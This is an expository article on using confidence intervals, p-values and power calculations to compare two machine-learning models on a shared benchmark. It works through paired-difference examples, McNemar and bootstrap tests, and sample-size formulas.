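# Tests Read Off Confidence Intervals, and Their Power in Comparisons of Machine-Learning Models

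## Two models, one test set: the quantities involved

To compare two machine-learning models, researchers usually give both the same test questions and see which has the higher average score. Another set of questions of the same kind and difficulty would have produced slightly different averages, and might have reversed the order of two close models. A confidence interval is a range of values for the difference between the models, wide enough to allow for this variation. The analyst can also use it as a test, rejecting the hypothesis that the models are equally good if the whole range lies on one side of zero. The test sometimes misses a real difference, and its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size.

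Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in 1934 and set it out more fully in 1937, according to Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how researchers understand such results. Evaluators of language models were late to adopt it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) described an industry habit of printing the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was more than noise.

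### Items, scores and the gap

An item is one test question, or any other input on which a model gets a score. In the simplest case the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model's mean score is its accuracy. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

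Model A is right on 720 + 80 = 800 items, an accuracy of 80%. Model B is right on 720 + 50 = 770, or 77%. The observed gap, the difference between the two mean scores on the tested items, is 3 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 130 discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the models tie on the other 870.

These counts are fictional but realistic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the counts for two older open-weight models, Google's gemma-7b and Meta's Llama-3-8B, on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with 1,267 items. Gemma-7b scored 78.5% and Llama-3-8B scored 77.1%, with 98 items that only gemma-7b got right and 81 that only Llama-3-8B got right. The overlap between A and B is also realistic. Their scores have a correlation of (0.72 − 0.80 × 0.77) / √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.23), about 0.62,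 and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for frontier models.

### Why the questions count as a sample

If only these 1,000 questions mattered, and each model always gave the same answer to the same question, A would beat B by 3 points on them and there would be nothing to test. Kotawala likewise says that unless the items are a sample from a larger population, the gap on them is a fixed quantity and no hypothesis test is needed.

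Most people who read a benchmark score, though, want to know how the models would do on other questions of the same sort. Miller therefore supposes that the test questions came at random from a hypothetical, infinite super-population. The true gap, Δ, is the difference between the two models' mean scores over that whole population. Nobody can observe Δ, but the observed gap is an estimate of it.

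According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, inferring expected performance from a benchmark score requires that the test data come from a fixed (if unknown) distribution and be independent of the models. A developer who trains a model on the test questions breaks the second condition. The model's score then partly measures memory, and no interval corrects for that. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call assumptions such as random sampling "deceptively simple to write down mathematically" and hard to satisfy or check in practice. Benchmarks are a clear case, because there is no list of all possible common-sense questions from which to draw a thousand. People write the questions or collect them from existing exams. So an interval for Δ estimates how far the gap might move with a fresh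 set of similar questions, but it doesn't measure how closely those questions resemble the ones users will ask.

Answer noise is a second source of luck. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Item noise, by contrast, comes from the choice of questions. Because of answer noise, a model's accuracy has to be estimated even when the questions are fixed. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on evaluation statistics, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include item noise, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy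 but not in generalized accuracy. The standard calculation below, with one answer per question, is for generalized accuracy. NIST finds that the same kind of calculation gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

### From the observed gap to an interval

The calculation starts from the paired difference, D: model A's score minus model B's score on the same item. In the example D is +1 on 80 items, −1 on 50 items and 0 on the remaining 870. Its average is the observed gap:

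(80 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.03

The next quantity is the standard deviation of D, written σ_D, which measures how widely the single differences scatter around their average. Its square, the variance, equals the average of the squared differences minus the square of their average. Squaring turns +1 and −1 alike into 1, so:

σ_D² = (80 + 50) / 1,000 − 0.03² = 0.13 − 0.0009 = 0.1291

σ_D = √0.1291 = 0.359

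This value is an estimate of the population's σ_D from the sample. Miller divides by 999 instead of the 1,000 used above, which changes only the fourth decimal place.

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed gap and the true gap over repeated samples. It is smaller than σ_D because an average over many items is steadier than a single item. When the items are independent draws, their variances add, so the sum of N differences has variance N × σ_D². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ_D² / N. The standard error is the square root of that:

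standard error = σ_D / √N = 0.3593 / √1,000 = 0.3593 / 31.62 = 0.0114, or 1.14 points

Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, are not independent draws, so this formula usually gives too small a number for them.

The last step uses the central limit theorem. An average of many independent draws follows a bell-shaped normal distribution quite closely, even when the single values look nothing like a bell curve (D takes only three values). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So in about 95% of repeated samples the observed gap lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, and whenever it does, a range reaching 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap contains the true one. For the example:

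1.96 × 1.14 = 2.23 points

3 − 2.23 = 0.77 and 3 + 2.23 = 5.23

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. A thousand items are enough for the normal approximation here. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred items.

The same steps applied to the Winogrande counts give a gap of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.06, and an interval from −0.7 to 3.4.

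Each model's score also has its own standard error, and published tables report this one more often. For a right-or-wrong score it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy. It is 1.26 points for model A and 1.33 for model B, so A's interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and B's is 74.4% to 79.6%. Real tables have similar figures. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects. The top two scored 29.1% and 27.8%, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points.

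The separate intervals for A and B overlap, yet the interval for their difference excludes zero. A claim about the difference therefore has to be based on the interval for the difference. Greenland and colleagues list concluding from overlapping intervals that there is no difference among the common misreadings of confidence intervals.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is the interval's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which an interval computed this way contains the true value. The particular interval from 0.8 to 5.2 either contains Δ or does not, and Greenland and colleagues count it as an error to say that a published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. That statement would require a prior distribution, an assumption about which gaps were likely before the data came in. Coverage also depends on the sampling assumptions, and if they fail, it may be well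 below 95%.

Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. Lytsy and colleagues describe a survey in which Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers a 95% interval and six false statements about it. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire, and some of their objections are fair. For example, one of the "false" statements was that we can be 95% confident the true mean lies in the interval, which is close to how many textbooks put it. But in a Spanish replication, 50 to 80% of first-year students endorsed each of the false statements, and the wording probably doesn't explain all of that.

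If a second team draws 1,000 fresh questions from the same population and computes its own observed gap, that gap has about an 83% chance of falling inside the first team's 95% interval, by the calculation in Greenland and colleagues. People often assume the chance is 95%. It is lower because both observed gaps differ from the true one, and the two errors add up when they are in opposite directions.

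### Two kinds of error, and power

The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the true gap is zero. The analyst rejects it when the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. In the running example the interval is 0.8 to 5.2, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis in favour of model A. The test is valid because an interval that covers the true gap 95% of the time will exclude zero only 5% of the time when the true gap is zero.

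That 5% is the significance level, α, the highest probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis that the analyst will accept. The analyst has to choose it before seeing the data. Neyman and Egon Pearson, who built this framework, thought of a test as a rule for acting and judged it by how often it would lead to mistakes over many uses. A Type I error is rejecting "no difference" when the true gap is zero, which might lead a company to pay to switch to a model that is no better than its old one. A Type II error is failing to reject "no difference" when the true gap is not zero, which might lead the company to overlook a better model.

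Failing to reject does not show that the models are equal. The Winogrande interval, from −0.7 to 3.4 points, includes zero, but the data are about as compatible with a 2.6-point lead for gemma-7b as with no gap.

Power is the probability that the test rejects "no difference" at a given true gap and sample size, which is one minus the probability of a Type II error. Greenland and colleagues stress that it is a pre-study probability, describing what would happen over repetitions of the same design before anyone has looked at a result. The same test set might give a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap and a poor chance of detecting a 1-point gap, so any figure for a benchmark's power has to be given with the gap it assumes.

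One result settles little, because another sample could reverse it. In the running example, if we drew another 1,000 questions from the same population and left both models unchanged, the discordant items might split 75 to 55 instead of 80 to 50. The observed gap would then be 2 points, the standard error would still be 1.14, and the interval would run from −0.2 to 4.2. Because that interval includes zero, the analyst who rejected "no difference" the first time would not reject it now. With 1,000 questions and a σ_D of about 0.36, how often would the interval exclude zero if the true gap were 1 point, or 3, or 5?

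## How a confidence interval becomes a test of no difference

How often the interval excludes zero depends on the true gap. When the true gap is zero, a 95% interval excludes zero at most 5% of the time, so rejecting "no difference" whenever the interval excludes zero is a test at the 5% significance level.

### From interval to test, and from test to interval

The same reasoning works for gaps other than zero. Take any candidate gap d, and reject the hypothesis that the true gap equals d whenever the interval excludes d. If the hypothesis is true, then d is the true gap, and the analyst makes a Type I error exactly when the interval misses the true gap:

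P(reject "Δ = d" when Δ = d) = P(interval excludes Δ) ≤ 0.05

The true gap is unknown, so the interval must reach 95% coverage whatever the gap is. If its actual coverage is lower, the test based on it rejects too often.

Shaw (2022), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Five*, proves this and also the converse, that tests can be used to build a confidence interval. Suppose we test every candidate gap at the 5% level and collect the ones the tests fail to reject. The test of the true gap wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time, so the collection contains the true gap at least 95% of the time, as a 95% confidence procedure must. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Neyman built intervals this way in 1937. For each possible value, he marked out the data that would count as compatible with it, and the confidence interval was the set of values compatible with the observed data.

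In the running example, the observed gap is 3 points and its standard error is 1.14. A test at the 5% level rejects any candidate gap more than 1.96 standard errors from the observed gap.

| Candidate gap (points) | Distance from 3, in standard errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.52 | reject |
| 0 | 2.64 | reject |
| 1 | 1.76 | fail to reject |
| 3 | 0 | fail to reject |
| 5 | 1.76 | fail to reject |
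| 6 | 2.64 | reject |

With finer steps, the test's result changes at 0.77 and 5.23, the two ends of the interval from the first calculation. The candidates that are not rejected form an unbroken range because this test depends only on a candidate's distance from the estimate. *Power-Constrained Limits* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2011), a paper on statistics for particle physics, warns that other families of tests can reject every candidate for some data, leaving no interval.

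### The p-value

A test result at the 5% level doesn't show whether the decision was close. The analyst can find out by varying α. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the confidence level from 95% to 99% and widens the interval, and each wider interval contains the narrower ones. As α falls, the interval eventually reaches zero. The p-value is the smallest α at which the interval still excludes zero.

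The observed gap between models A and B is 3 points, which is 3 / 1.136 = 2.64 standard errors from zero. A normal distribution has about 0.8% of its probability further than 2.64 standard deviations from its centre, so p is 0.008. The 99% interval, from 0.1 to 5.9 points, still excludes zero, but the 99.5% interval, from −0.2 to 6.2, includes it. For the Winogrande pair from the first section, gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, p is 0.20, so only intervals with confidence below 80% exclude zero.

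Comparing p with α gives the same result as checking whether the interval contains zero, provided both use the same calculation. The p-value also shows how borderline the result was, while the interval shows the range of gaps that the data have not ruled out. That range can't be worked out from the p-value alone, because a large gap measured roughly and a small gap measured precisely may have the same p-value.

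### One direction, and margins other than zero

Suppose a company already uses model B and will switch to model A only if A is better. The null hypothesis is then that the true gap, A minus B, is zero or less, and the matching interval has a lower limit but no upper one. Error Statistics' *Duality* (2014) illustrates the match with the mean of 25 observations that have a standard deviation of 1, which gives a standard error of 0.2. At α = 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis that the true mean is zero or less when the observed mean exceeds 1.645 × 0.2 ≈ 0.33, which is also when the lower limit, the observed mean minus 0.33, is above zero.

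For A and B, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 3 − 1.645 × 1.136 = 1.1 points. It is higher than the two-sided interval's lower limit of 0.8 because the whole 5% risk of error is now on one side. The company has to choose the direction before it sees the scores. If it tests in the direction of whichever model is ahead, it will wrongly reject the hypothesis of no difference about 10% of the time.

One-sided upper limits can rule out a lead that is too small for the benchmark to detect, and two-sided intervals share this weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose that A and B are equally good and an analyst computes an upper limit on A's lead as the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 1.14 points, the benchmark is too noisy to distinguish a lead of 0.1 points from no lead. Yet the upper limit falls below 0.1 in about 6% of samples, and the analyst then concludes that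 A's lead is smaller than 0.1 points. Cowan and colleagues call this spurious exclusion. They propose that physicists exclude a value only if the test has at least a 16% chance of rejecting it when the true effect is zero. Under that rule, the upper limit could never fall below 0.64 standard errors, or about 0.7 points here. However, the interval then covers the smallest values 100% of the time instead of 95%.

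Zero may also be the wrong gap to test. If switching models pays off only when A leads by more than 2 points, the null hypothesis should be that the true gap is 2 points or less. The lower limit of 1.1 is below 2, so the company can't reject that hypothesis, even though it can reject "A is no better than B". With a margin of 1 point, the company could reject the null hypothesis, but only narrowly (p = 0.04).

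Under the rule Shaw gives, a hypothesis that allows a range of values is accepted if the whole confidence interval lies inside that range, rejected if no part of it does, and left undecided otherwise. The two-sided interval from 0.8 to 5.2 therefore leaves the company undecided about "2 points or less". A test of "the gap is exactly zero" can never end in acceptance, because an interval with any width does not fit inside a single point. Showing that two models are practically equal requires naming a range around zero that counts as equal, as in an equivalence test.

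### Why the interval must be for the difference

Readers of published tables often compare the models' separate intervals by eye. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, described this habit as common among data analysts. It persists in other sciences too, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, warns against it.

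For models A and B the habit gives the wrong answer, because their separate intervals overlap by about 2 points although the interval for the difference excludes zero. The separate intervals stop overlapping only when the observed gap is larger than their two half-widths added together:

1.96 × (1.26 + 1.33) = 5.1 points

The interval for the difference excludes zero when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 × 1.14 = 2.2 points. If the true gap were 3 points, the observed gap would reach 5.1 points in only about 3% of samples.

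The standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors, so whenever two intervals of this kind don't overlap, the interval for the difference also excludes zero. If they do overlap, the interval for the difference may or may not exclude zero.

The size of the error is easiest to work out for two models scored on separate, independent sets of items, each with standard error s. Their 95% intervals fail to overlap when the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. Independent variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²) = 1.41s. The gap must therefore exceed 3.92 / 1.41 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which happens about 0.6% of the time if the models are equal. Someone who waits for the intervals to separate is testing at about the 0.6% level while believing it is 5%. Giles (2017), an econometrician, gives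 the level as 0.5%.

*Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of the overlap method, simulated 10,000 comparisons and found that 95% intervals failed to overlap in 0.54% of them. 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test. Algebra gives almost the same figure. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, intervals with half-widths of 1.39 standard errors separate when the estimates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference, and that half-width corresponds to 83% confidence.

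Printing 84% intervals would not fix the problem in tables of model scores, because the method assumes independent samples and models on a benchmark usually answer the same items. Scores on shared items tend to rise and fall together, which shrinks the standard error of the difference by an amount that varies between pairs of models. For A and B, a gap of 5.1 points is 4.5 standard errors of the paired difference, so requiring that their intervals not overlap means testing at a level below 1 in 100,000.

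Kotawala gives a more extreme example from real data. Two closely related open-weight models, calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, scored 73.0% and 71.9% on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro. Their separate 95% intervals, 72.2 to 73.8 and 71.1 to 72.7, overlap. But the models disagreed on only 364 items, and calme-3.2-78b was right on 253 of them. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.9 to 1.5 points, and p is about 1 in 10 trillion.

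### When the test and the interval disagree

An interval for the difference can still contradict a test of the difference if the two come from different calculations. Kotawala found such a case on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Gemma-7b scored 82.5% and Llama-3-8B scored 82.0% on the same 10,042 items. There were 295 items that only gemma-7b got right and 249 that only Llama-3-8B got right, so the observed gap is 46 / 10,042, or 0.46 points. Four standard methods split two against two:

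| Method | Result | Rejects "no difference" at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test, chi-squared form | p = 0.049 | yes |
| Exact binomial test | p = 0.054 | no |
| Mid-p test | p = 0.049 | yes |
| Paired bootstrap interval | contains zero | no |

The first three methods use only the 544 discordant items. If the models are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. In 544 tosses we expect 272 heads, with a standard deviation of √544 / 2 = 11.7. The observed 295 is 23 more than expected, or 1.97 standard deviations, just past the cut-off of 1.96. The chi-squared form of McNemar's test makes this calculation with a normal curve. The exact test instead adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 295 to 249.

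The two p-values differ in how much of the probability of exactly 295 they include. The exact test includes all of it, while a smooth curve cut at 295 includes about half. The mid-p test includes half by definition, so it also gives 0.049.

To make the bootstrap interval, the analyst draws 10,042 items at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, computes the gap on them, and does this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting gaps, so it leaves out 2.5% at each end. For this pair, a normal approximation puts about 2.55% of the gaps at zero or below, so zero falls just inside the interval, and another run of random draws might have put it outside. The formula from the first section, applied to the same counts, gives an interval from 0.003 to 0.913 points, which excludes zero.

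The rule that a test rejects exactly when the interval excludes zero holds only when both use the same statistic and estimate its variability in the same way. An interval that matches the exact test must contain all the hypothesized differences that the test fails to reject. If a table reports an exact p-value beside a bootstrap interval, the two can contradict each other when the result is close to the significance threshold.

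In Kotawala's simulations of comparisons on 500 items, all four methods rejected a true null hypothesis at a rate within about 1 percentage point of the intended 5%. The exact test was slightly more conservative. In simulations set up for 80% power, its median power was 76%, against 79% for the other three. Analysts can defend any of the four if they choose it before seeing the data, but trying all four and reporting whichever one rejects pushes the error rate above 5%. For the HellaSwag pair, it makes little sense to treat 0.049 and 0.054 as opposite findings, since the evidence against "no difference" is nearly the same in both.

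### Interval length and power

Correct coverage limits the Type I error rate but doesn't guarantee a useful test. Shaw describes a way to build valid 95% intervals that always contain zero, so the test never finds a difference. The interval includes every candidate gap under which the observed data are more than 0.05 times as probable as they are under a gap of zero. It leaves out the true gap only when the data are at least 20 times as probable under zero as under the true gap. That ratio averages at most 1 over repeated samples, so it reaches 20 in at most 1 sample in 20, and the interval contains the true gap at least 95% of the time. Zero is always included because comparing it with itself gives a ratio of 1, which is above 0.05.

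In the running example, this recipe gives an interval from −1.1 to 7.1 points, while the usual one gives 0.8 to 5.2. A test based on this recipe would never reject "no difference", however far apart the models were, so it has zero power. Shaw argues that two statisticians with the same data can reach different conclusions about the same hypothesis, depending on which intervals they construct.

Power is the usual basis for choosing between valid methods. Failing to reject a wrong value is the same as having that value inside the interval, so a method with more power covers wrong values less often. Bugni, Obradović and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power Properties of Inference for Parameters with Interval Identified Sets*, ranked four published methods by power. The methods are for quantities that the data can only narrow down to a range, such as an average score with some answers missing,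 which lies between the average with every missing answer marked wrong and the average with every one marked right. All four have the right coverage in large samples. Two of them, including the easiest to compute, were equally powerful and had more power than the other two, whose power could fall when the range was estimated more precisely.

Jayanta Kumar Ghosh and John Pratt independently published the general link between length and power in 1961. The Ghosh–Pratt identity is:

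expected length of the interval = ∫ P(interval contains d) dd, over all wrong values d

If we divide the line of possible gaps into tiny slivers, the length of an interval is the total width of the slivers inside it. Averaged over repeated samples, each sliver contributes its width times the probability that the interval contains it. The true gap is a single point with no width, so leaving it out of the sum doesn't change the average length.

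The running example can check this. The usual interval is 3.92 standard errors long, or 4.45 points. The chance that it contains a given wrong value depends on how far that value is from the true gap:

| Distance from the true gap (standard errors) | Chance that the interval contains the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% |
| 3 | 14.9% |
| 4 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

These chances add up to 1.485. Doubling that sum covers both sides of the true gap, and adding 0.95, the chance for the true gap itself, covers the values closest to it. The total is 2 × 1.485 + 0.95 = 3.92 standard errors, the length of the interval.

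Each chance in the table is also the probability of a Type II error when the analyst tests that wrong value. A method with a shorter expected interval therefore makes fewer Type II errors in total, so it has more power on average over the values tested, but not necessarily against each one. For example, suppose the analyst takes the usual interval, the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and adds zero as an isolated point whenever it is missing. The length stays the same, because a point has no width, but the test can no longer reject "no difference". Without the added point, the chance of excluding zero depends only on how many standard errors separate zero from the true gap, so anything that shortens the interval raises the power at every true gap other than zero.

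## Why power rises toward one with sample size and with the true gap

Let μ be the distance between zero and the true gap, counted in standard errors:

μ = |Δ| / (σ_D / √N) = |Δ| × √N / σ_D

A larger true gap raises μ, and a larger test set raises it by shrinking the standard error. Both affect power only through μ.

### The power function

Suppose model A is better, so Δ is positive. Over repeated samples, the observed gap follows a normal distribution centred on Δ, with the standard error as its standard deviation. Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives a number z that follows a normal distribution centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval excludes zero when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

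Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution (centre 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. The probability that z exceeds 1.96 is then Φ(μ − 1.96), and the probability that it falls below −1.96 is Φ(−μ − 1.96). Power is the sum of the two:

power = Φ(μ − 1.96) + Φ(−μ − 1.96)

Kotawala gives the same formula for paired comparisons of language models.

In the running example 13% of the items are discordant, so σ_D² is 0.13 − Δ². If the true gap is 3 points, σ_D is 0.359 and the standard error with 1,000 items is 1.14 points, so μ is 2.64. The first term is Φ(0.68) = 0.752 and the second is about 2 in a million, so the power is 75%.

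The second term is the chance that the whole interval lies below zero and the analyst rejects "no difference" in favour of the worse model. It matters only when μ is small. At a true gap of 1 point and 1,000 items, the two terms are 13.95% and 0.23%, so about one rejection in 60 would favour the wrong model. At a gap of zero, each term is 2.5%, so the power equals the significance level, 5%.

Power rises as μ increases. A small increase in μ raises the first term at a rate equal to the height of the normal curve at μ − 1.96, and lowers the second at a rate equal to its height at μ + 1.96. The curve is highest at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Since μ − 1.96 is always nearer to zero than μ + 1.96, the gain exceeds the loss.

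If we hold the share of discordant items at 13%, the formula gives these values:

| True gap | 250 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 2,000 items | 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 10% | 14% | 24% | 42% |
| 2 points | 14% | 24% | 42% | 70% | 94% |
| 3 points | 26% | 46% | 75% | 96% | 99.96% |
| 5 points | 60% | 88% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With 1,000 items, the interval excludes zero in about one sample in seven if the true gap is 1 point, three in four if it is 3 points, and almost all if it is 5. Along the table's diagonals, a 1-point gap with 1,000 items has the same power as a 2-point gap with 250, and a 1-point gap with 4,000 items has the same power as a 2-point gap with 1,000. Halving the gap halves μ, and restoring μ takes four times as many items because μ grows with the square root of N.

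Power grows slowly at both ends of the curve. At a 3-point gap, doubling the test set from 500 to 1,000 items adds 29 percentage points of power, while doubling it from 2,000 to 4,000 adds only 4, because power is already close to one.

### Why power tends to one

For any fixed gap other than zero, power approaches one as the test set size N grows. The interval's width shrinks to zero and its centre, the observed gap, converges to the true gap, so the interval almost always excludes zero once N is large enough.

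For the 3-point gap, the half-width of the interval is 1.96 × 0.359 / √N, which drops below 1.5 points once N passes about 2,200. Beyond that, the interval excludes zero unless the observed gap falls more than 1.5 points short of the true one. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, the chance that an average differs from its expected value by more than k standard errors is at most 1/k². With 4,000 items the standard error is 0.57 points, so 1.5 points is 2.64 standard errors and the chance that the interval includes zero is at most 14%. With 40,000 items it is at most 1.4%, and the bound falls in proportion to 1/N. The same argument works for a gap of any size, with half the gap in place of 1.5 points and a larger N if the gap is smaller.

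In practice the analyst estimates σ_D from the sample, but this doesn't affect the limit. D lies between −1 and 1, so the estimate can't exceed 1, and the half-width is at most 1.96 / √N.

The result holds well beyond this test. Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, state it for "most reasonable tests", reasoning that unlimited data should separate the two hypotheses completely. *A robust and p-hacking-proof significance test under variance uncertainty* (2025) proves that the power of a one-sided test tends to one even in the worst case when the noise may change from one observation to the next, within fixed limits.

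If one model saw some of the test questions in training, though, the observed gap converges to the wrong value as the sample grows, and the interval narrows around that value.

Because power tends to one as the sample grows, a rejection does not show that the gap is important. With about a million items, the test would detect a true gap of 0.1 points 80% of the time, though few users would notice a gap that small.

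### How fast the misses disappear

Chebyshev's bound is very loose. The power formula puts the miss rate, one minus the power, at 0.045% for 4,000 items, where the bound allows 14%. The formula also shows the shape of the decline. Once μ is above 1.96,

miss rate ≤ ½ × exp(−(μ − 1.96)² / 2)

and μ² is N × Δ² / σ_D². For large N, therefore, the exponent grows in proportion to N, and the miss rate falls exponentially.

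In the running example Δ² / (2σ_D²) is 0.0035, so once the sample is large, about every 660 additional items cut the miss rate to a tenth. An exact calculation, using the 8% of items that only A gets right and the 5% that only B gets right, gives 655. The miss rate falls more slowly at first because the interval's half-width still takes up much of the distance from the true gap to zero. Between 2,000 and 4,000 items it falls from 3.8% to 0.045%, or tenfold for every 1,040 items.

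A normal approximation isn't a safe guide to probabilities this small, so the exponential fall needs a proof without it. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. For N independent differences that all lie between −1 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of its true value by t or more is at most exp(−N × t² / 2). The interval misses the gap only if the observed gap is within one half-width of zero, and the half-width is at most 1.96 / √N. Setting t to Δ − 1.96 / √N gives

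miss rate ≤ exp(−(Δ√N − 1.96)² / 2)

whenever Δ√N is above 1.96. The rate of decline in this bound is slower than the true one, but it is still exponential in N.

### Gaps that shrink as the test set grows

At a fixed true gap, the power of nearly every sensible test approaches one as the sample grows, so the limit doesn't distinguish good tests from bad ones. Casella and Consonni describe the usual remedy, which is to make the problem harder by letting the true gap shrink toward zero as the sample grows. The limiting power then depends on how fast the gap shrinks compared with the standard error, which shrinks at the rate 1/√N.

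Suppose the gap is 3 points at 1,000 items and then shrinks at one of three rates, with 13% of the items still discordant:

| Items | Gap ∝ 1/√N | Power | Gap ∝ 1/N | Power | Gap ∝ 1/N^¼ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 75% | 3.00 | 75% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.30 | 13% | 1.69 | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.03 | 6% | 0.95 | over 99.99% |

When the gap shrinks like 1/√N, it shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so μ stays at about 2.6. The power then approaches a value between α and one, here 75%, as the test set grows. If the gap shrinks faster, μ goes to zero and the power falls to α. If it shrinks more slowly, μ grows without limit and the power tends to one. The proof in *A robust and p-hacking-proof significance test under variance uncertainty* also covers this last case.

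If the gap shrinks faster than 1/√N, the power of every test falls toward its significance level or below. This follows from a general bound quoted by Casella and Consonni, that the power of any test exceeds its significance level by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any one event. When the gap shrinks this fast, data generated with it become practically identical to data generated without it, so that difference goes to zero. Casella and Consonni conclude, in agreement with standard textbooks, that only the 1/√N rate is useful for comparing tests, because power can approach one at slower rates and no test is useful at faster ones.

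By the same arithmetic, if a benchmark becomes four times as large while the typical gap between neighbouring leading models halves, it is no better at separating those models than before.

If α is fixed, the power tends to one for any gap that shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. This is no longer guaranteed when α is tightened as the data grow, as it is in some methods for choosing between models. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, selects a model with one extra parameter only when z exceeds √(ln N), which is 2.6 at 1,000 observations and 3.7 at a million. Casella and Consonni analyse a construction by Yang (2005) in which the true effect is always half of such a rising threshold. The effect shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, so μ grows without limit, but the power goes to zero because the threshold exceeds μ by a growing amount. If the effect equals the threshold, the power is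 50% at every sample size, and if it exceeds the threshold by any fixed proportion, the power tends to one.

### The required sample size

An analyst planning a comparison usually starts from the power and works back to the number of items. For 80% power, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors in 80% of samples. In a normal distribution 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, which is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero. Miller derives his sample-size formula in the same way, from a hypothetical measurement that lies exactly on the boundary between the two errors. It follows that

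|Δ| = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / √N

and solving for N gives the required sample size:

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D² / Δ²

This leaves out the second term of the power function, the chance of rejecting in the wrong direction. Kotawala notes that this term contributes less than 0.001 at 80% power.

For the running example, with the multipliers carried to more decimal places,

N* = 7.849 × 0.1291 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,126 items

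A benchmark of 1,000 items gives slightly less than the conventional 80% power to detect a true gap of 3 points. Miller's worked example for the same gap requires 969 questions. He assumes two models with no answer noise whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which makes σ_D² 0.111 instead of the running example's 0.129. From these invented but reasonable parameters, he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. That figure is specific to a gap of about 3 points. The running example needs about 4,530 items for a gap of 1.5 points and about 10,200 for a gap of 1 point.

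For the 3-point gap, 90% power takes about 1,510 items and 99% power takes only about 2,640, because the probability of a miss falls quickly once μ is well above 1.96.

Kotawala tested the formula on real scores from three pairs of open-weight models with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points. For each pair he computed N*, drew that many benchmark items at random with replacement, and ran McNemar's test, repeating the draw and the test 1,000 times. The test rejected in 80 to 83% of the trials. With 20% fewer items it rejected in 69 to 72% (the formula predicts 71%), and with 20% more it rejected in 88 to 89% (the formula predicts 87%). These are wide gaps, but in his simulations with gaps of 2, 4 and 8 points, a bootstrap test also reached 80% power within 5% of N*.

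The agreement shows that the formula is accurate when the analyst puts in the right gap and σ_D. In planning, both are guesses, and an error in the gap matters most. An analyst who plans for a gap of 3 points and collects 1,126 items has only about 46% power if the true gap is 2 points.

### The minimum detectable effect

Often the number of items is already fixed, because somebody else built the benchmark. The analyst can then solve the same equation for the gap, which gives the minimum detectable effect:

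minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / √N

With 1,000 items and 13% discordant, this is 3.2 points. It falls to 2.3 points at 2,000 items and 1.6 at 4,000.

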